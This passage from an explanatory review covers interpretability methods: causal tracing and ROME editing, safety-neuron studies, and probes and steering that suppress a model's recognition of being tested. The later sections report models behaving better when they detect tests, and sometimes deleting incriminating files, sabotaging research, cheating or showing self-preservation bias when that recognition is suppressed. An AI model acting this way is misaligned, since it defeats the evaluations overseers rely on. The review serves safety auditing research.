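Researchers usually build such monitors with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses them to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In six open-weight models, a linear probe could separate tests from other prompts at some layers. Only some of the models' outputs stated this recognition, and steering along the probe's direction gave only partial control over it. The direction was therefore more useful for detecting evaluation awareness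 than for changing it.

A causal role can still make a monitor more reliable. If $r$ is only a copy, an update to the model might create another route to the behaviour that leaves $r$ unchanged. A component on the main route is harder to bypass, though a backup could still do so. Developers therefore need to retest a monitor on new kinds of prompts and after every update, whatever the component's causal scores.

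### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Many researchers have assumed that finding the components responsible for a behaviour shows where to intervene. The best-known test of this assumption concerns facts.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then added random noise to the subject's initial vectors, which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored clean activations at one token and layer of the noisy run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. This is denoising, which tests whether the restored activations are sufficient to recover the answer.

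Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues then repeated the residual stream restoration while holding the MLP layers at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, which suggests that the earlier effect had passed through the middle MLP layers.

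They tested this conclusion by editing the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the subject's last token form a key $k_*$, and the layer's output for that key is a value. To insert a new fact, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

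$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as support for their account of where models store facts.

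An edit that works in the chosen layer might work equally well in other layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better in layers with larger tracing effects.

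The size of the tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. Tracing also located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit, yet edits in that range still worked.

Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and how much more by adding the tracing effect. They repeated this for other measures of success and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. In a variant called fact forcing, which closely resembles causal tracing, they trained the model to give the true answer even when the subject was noisy.

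| Edit | Variation explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer, original wording (ROME) | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false answer, paraphrased prompts (ROME) | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Erase a fact (ROME) | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Fact forcing (fine-tuning five layers) | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. There was much more variation to explain with paraphrased prompts, but tracing still added only 2.4 points to the share explained. The result was similar for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. It was also similar when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them, so switching from a sufficiency test to a necessity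 test doesn't solve the problem.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing measures where the model carries a fact now, while someone editing the model needs to know where a change would produce a new answer. Suppose the output is $y = p + q$, where $p = 1$ carries the current answer and $q = 0$ is unused. Denoising $p$ has an effect of 1, and denoising $q$ has no effect. But someone who wants to raise $y$ to 3 can add 2 to either. The gradient is 1 for both, so in this example it is a better guide to editing than denoising.

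The original account is partly defensible. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so successful edits in several middle layers fit their view. But if they are right, editing is a poor test of where a particular fact is. ROME also worked well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME performs best on average. Their experiments cover short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

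Researchers continued to use tracing to choose where to edit after this dispute. In the two-layer toy model in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), tracing gave the first MLP layer a higher score than the second, so the researchers edited the first.

Newer work on safety training also intervenes on selected neurons. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified neurons that they describe as consistently crucial for handling harmful queries. They then trained models through those neurons, which cut a score for harmful responses from 65.5 to 2.0 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 70.8 to 4.5 in a Mistral model. These large improvements don't by themselves establish that the choice of neurons mattered. Establishing that requires training an equal number of other neurons and getting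 a worse result.

*Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* gives some evidence that it can matter which neurons are trained. It uses a gradient-based score to choose them, and identifies "interference neurons" that hinder safety improvements when training changes them indiscriminately. A gradient is a sensible guide for this choice because it measures the effect of small changes, and training consists of many small changes.

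Developers who want to edit a model or remove knowledge from it can try several locations and compare the results. In the study of GPT-J, a layer's average editing success predicted the outcome of an edit far better than tracing the individual fact did. For unlearning, the comparison should also cover unrelated knowledge and paraphrases, since an edit may suppress one wording of a fact without removing the others.

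### Restoring safe behaviour

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), later published as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked whether a small share of neurons could account for the effects of safety training. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models to follow instructions, then trained each further to avoid harmful answers.

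They ranked neurons by how much the safety training had changed their activations. For neuron $i$, the score over $T$ generated tokens is

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\big)^2}$$

A high score shows only that the neuron changed. To test whether the changes mattered, Chen and colleagues copied the safety-trained activations of the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons into the model from before safety training. For each token of an answer, they ran both models on the text so far, copied the activations, generated the token and added it to the text. These neurons made up 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

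Chen and colleagues report that this patch recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores. On Beavertails, a set of questions that invite harmful answers, the patch lowered Llama 2's average score from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 after full safety training. Gemma's fell from −8.2 to −12.6, compared with −13.6. Dividing −12.6 by −13.6 gives 93%, but the patch closed only 4.4 points of a 5.4-point gap, or 81%. The share of the gap closed is the better measure because it is zero when the patch does nothing.

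The reported scores give the following shares:

| Model | Instruction-trained, Beavertails | Instruction-trained, HarmBench | Original model, Beavertails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 102% | 81% | 67% |
| Mistral | 97% | 82% | 66% |
| Gemma | 81% | 71% | 63% |

HarmBench is another set of harmful requests. The last column shows what happened when Chen and colleagues patched the same number of neurons in the model from before any instruction training, which recovered only about two thirds of the gap. The neurons are therefore largely sufficient in a model that already follows instructions, and less so in one that doesn't.

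The controls are good. Random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and neurons with lower change scores had much less effect than those with the highest scores. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

Two features of the design made recovery easier, though. First, the training method only rescaled activations in the MLP layers, so copying every MLP neuron would have reproduced the safety-trained model exactly. Copying only about 5% of them came close. Ordinary training changes many more weights, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how this would affect their findings. Second, each copied activation came from a complete run of the safety-trained model, so late neurons already reflected the effects of earlier ones. In Llama 2 and Mistral, most of the selected neurons were in deep layers.

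Chen and colleagues conclude that safety alignment "relies on" these neurons, which is a claim about necessity. Their restoration test can't support it, since other neurons might keep the model safe if these failed. The obvious test is to patch in the other direction, from the earlier model into the safety-trained one. The closest experiment they describe replaced about 15,000 neurons' activations in the safety-trained model with those from a model trained to be helpful. The harm score rose by 9.7 in Llama 2, 7.4 in Mistral and 2.8 in Gemma. The safety-trained model is therefore vulnerable to changes in these neurons, but the inserted activations may have pushed it towards harmful answers as well as removing what kept it safe. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports testing neurons involved in refusal by both activating and suppressing them.

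The neurons were also useful for monitoring. A classifier that read 1,500 of them before the model began its answer predicted whether the answer would be harmful with an average accuracy of 79.4% across four datasets it hadn't trained on. The advantage over reading random neurons was greatest when the classifier read only a few. Neither this accuracy nor the restoration result implies the other.

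These studies define "safety neuron" differently. *SafeSeek* (2026) sets out the formulas. Chen and colleagues compare activations before and after safety training, while Zhao and colleagues compare how often a neuron activates on harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons make up less than 1% of the model and Chen and colleagues' make up 3% to 6%, but these figures don't conflict because they count different things.

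### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety evaluation and still misbehave in use. Auditors have therefore begun to suppress models' internal representations of being tested and check whether their behaviour gets worse. This tests whether those representations are necessary for safe behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such an experiment. The company identified learned features associated with fake or suspicious situations, and made vectors from pairs of contrasting descriptions, such as an AI being tested and an AI talking with a user. It then steered the model away from these test-related representations in scenarios where the model could misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files.

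| Scenarios | Normal runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypot result came from 100 prompts. Most vectors produced misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of runs, and the 8–9% was the maximum. Zero misaligned actions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the smallest increases may be due to chance, but the largest probably aren't. The research sabotage increase was one or a few runs out of 50.

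Anthropic also steered with ten random features at the same strength as the test-related ones. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misaligned actions, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. Even with the test-related features suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and suppression sometimes raised its misbehavior rate above Claude Sonnet 4's.

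These results show that the model's good behaviour depended partly on the suppressed representations, at least on some prompts. The rate under suppression doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the prompts still looked artificial and Anthropic chose the steering strengths to make the effects as large as possible without seriously degrading the answers. Steering also subtracts a chosen amount instead of setting the representation to the value it would have in a real conversation, so it can push the activation past that value.

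A vector might also combine test recognition with something else, such as ethical reasoning. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the contrasting descriptions nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule out the possibility. In one run, the steered model deleted files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available, or may have impaired its reasoning.

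It is also unclear whether recognising a test makes the model behave well directly, or only by leading it to write that it is being tested, which then influences what it does next. Anthropic found that conditions with fewer mentions of testing tended to have more concerning behaviour, but either route would produce this pattern. Researchers could separate the two by suppressing the representation while holding the written reasoning fixed, as in causal mediation analysis. In one example, suppression changed the model's behaviour on a prompt where its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that the writing isn't the whole explanation.

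To test whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic took ten answers from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. They therefore explain little of the natural variation in behaviour, although steering with them can change behaviour.

When suppression has no effect, the model may behave well for other reasons, or another representation of being tested may be producing the same behaviour. Ruling out the second explanation would require suppressing several such representations together and searching again for any that remain. It also helps to try the method on a model known to behave differently when tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model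 to write Python code with type hints during tests but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints, so the method can reveal this kind of dependence.

The same paper notes that in earlier experiments, steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model showed self-preservation bias 33.2% of the time. Steering to suppress test awareness lowered that rate to 22.4%, but steering to increase test awareness also lowered it, to 27.0%. Small steps in opposite directions should have opposite effects, so two reductions suggest general disruption, a strongly nonlinear response or noise. The paper cautions that the model's results varied a lot.

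Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had produced "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

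For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an automated investigator examined internal readouts from audits, and a judge model scored whether recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge gave a high score to 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this recognition's effect on behaviour. The objection is sound because a readout can show that the model represented the situation as a test, but showing that this caused a change in its choice requires an intervention.

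Researchers can also intervene through the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. In one honeypot environment, this reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The result is tentative, but it shows that recognising a test can greatly change this model's behaviour.

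Adding a line to the prompt that says a scenario is a test measures whether recognising the test is sufficient for good behaviour, while suppressing that recognition measures whether it is necessary. The two experiments can give different results. If a model already recognises the scenario as a test, telling it so may change nothing, even though its good behaviour depends on that recognition. An audit that ran only the prompt experiment would miss this dependence.

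### What to report

Researchers who call a component important should state:

- **The measure:** which of the five scores they used, and what counted as a component.
- **The baseline:** the value that replaced the activation or, for steering, the vector and its strength.
- **The direction:** whether they removed the component from a working run or supplied it to a failing one, and what the rest of the model was doing.
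- **The prompts:** which prompts they used, how they paired or corrupted them, and how much the effect varied between them.
- **The metric:** the number they measured and its values without any intervention.
- **Sets:** whether they tested components together and searched for backups, and how random sets of the same size performed.

For example, "these neurons are important for safety" could become: "We copied the activations of 20,000 MLP neurons from a safety-trained Llama 2 model into its instruction-trained predecessor at every generated token. On 200 Beavertails prompts, the average harm score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained model. Copying the activations of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. We did not test whether the safety-trained model stays safe without these neurons."
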